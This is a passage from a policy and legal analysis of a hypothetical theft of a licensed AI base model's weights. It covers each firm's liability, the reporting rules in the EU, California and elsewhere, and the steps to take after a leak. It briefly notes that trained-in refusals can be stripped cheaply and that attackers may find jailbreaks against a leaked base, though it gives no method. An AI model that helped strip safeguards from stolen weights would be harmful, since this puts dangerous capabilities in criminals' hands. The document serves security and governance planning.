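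RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats weights as easier to protect than know-how, because a company can keep weights on central, secured servers, while techniques spread through documents, conversations and people's memories. A gives up much of that advantage when it sends the base weights to customers. It should require customers to protect the weights as well as it protects its own copy, and check that they do.

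Even careless storage wouldn't automatically make A liable for what a thief did. American courts have long disagreed about a similar question, whether drivers who leave their keys in a parked car must pay for a crash that a thief causes. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. After the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, A would find it hard to argue that a leak was unforeseeable.

A can't defend itself by pointing to B's adapter, because the thief never had it, and safety tests run with the adapter loaded describe C's product, not the stolen file. A has a better argument about causation, which is that refusals trained into the weights wouldn't have stopped this criminal either, since removing them can cost as little as tens of dollars. That is convincing for a skilled attacker, but less so for a teenager who downloads a leaked file and uses it unmodified. By arguing this, A also admits that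 it never expected refusals to protect a stolen base, which draws attention to its security and to the dangerous knowledge it left in the model.

B has a stronger defence because it published the adapter for licensed users, who had an obvious lawful use for it, and didn't supply the base. Making stolen weights more useful shouldn't by itself make B responsible. B's risk increases if it advertises that the adapter works with leaked copies, or trains a new version on one. American trade secret law can hold people liable for using a secret that they know, or should know, someone obtained improperly. B should therefore keep proof that its training copy came from A. It could also require proof of a licence before each download, though that wouldn't stop people using copies already in circulation.

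If C's copy was the source, what C owes depends mainly on its contract with A. A well-drafted licence would set security requirements, a deadline for reporting a suspected leak, a duty to preserve records, and a limit on damages. Without such terms, A would have to show that C was careless or broke a duty of confidence. C might also owe B compensation if a private adapter leaked with the base. An employee who copied the file could face a separate claim, but is unlikely to be able to pay for the loss of a whole model. In August 2025, xAI sued a former researcher for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok model to OpenAI, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

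### Security and reporting duties

The specific legal duties to protect weights apply to much larger models than A's. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must secure the model and the equipment that holds it. In California, large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights, according to the National Law Review.

Reporting duties depend on the consequences of a leak as well as the size of the model. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and helps providers show they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it calls for an initial report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, the initial report is due within five days.

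California's rule is narrower. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore have nothing to report under that provision until someone was hurt. In September 2026, the state office that receives the reports told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

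More general laws may also apply. The table compares them.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it apply to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | 2 to 15 days | No, A's base is too small |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of frontier weights that results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, A's base is too small |
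| EU data protection law | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Possibly, if someone can extract personal data from the weights |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Only if A's shares trade publicly in the US |

For a private company with an 8-billion-parameter base, the most important deadlines will probably be those in its own contracts. A should write a deadline for reporting leaks into every licence, because it can't respond to a leak that C doesn't report.

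### What to do after a leak

A should first confirm that the file is real. It can compare hashes, then embeddings, then next-token probabilities on a few fixed prompts. Asking the model who made it proves little, because models often give the wrong answer. A should open the file on an isolated computer, since files in some older formats can run hidden code when loaded.

The next step is to find which copy leaked. The watermark may identify the customer, and the file's version and number format can narrow the search. A and C should save their access logs before routine deletion removes them. They should also cancel any credentials the thief might still be using, because the thief could use them to leak the next version of the base too.

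A then has to notify everyone affected, including B, every licensee, A's insurer, and any regulator entitled to know, starting with whoever it must tell soonest. The notice should state which files got out, which did not, and what A hasn't yet established. Hugging Face's disclosure is a reasonable example to follow because it distinguished the internal data that intruders had reached from the public models.

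A should send takedown requests the same day, because each new copy makes the next request less useful. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints that are as specific as possible, so A should list exact addresses and files. It should also name any software or documentation in the package, since copyright in the weights themselves is doubtful. If an uploader disputes the request, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Takedowns can keep a leaked model off the main platforms, where most casual users would look for it, but they can't remove copies that people already have.

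B should warn everyone who uses the adapter. Their products are as safe as before, but attackers can now study the base in private and may find jailbreaks that work on the combined model. Users should also download the base only from A and check its hash, because someone may have altered a leaked copy. B can collect new attacks and send out a retrained adapter, which will protect C's customers but not anyone harmed by the stolen base.

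Finally, A has to reassess the base as if it had no safeguards, testing it without B's adapter and again after hostile fine-tuning to find out what a capable criminal could do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes this approach to weights the company was about to publish, since it couldn't withdraw them or add protections later. A can't do either with a leaked base. If the tests reveal a serious danger, such as an ability to attack a common type of software, A can warn the people who would have to defend against it.

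By then, though, A can do little more than issue a warning. Running the same tests before release would have cost no more, and A could still have filtered the training data, delayed the licence, or kept the base on its own servers and let B and C use it there. A would also have learned how much security the file needed. If A wouldn't publish the base without the adapter, every company that holds a copy has to protect it accordingly from the day it arrives.
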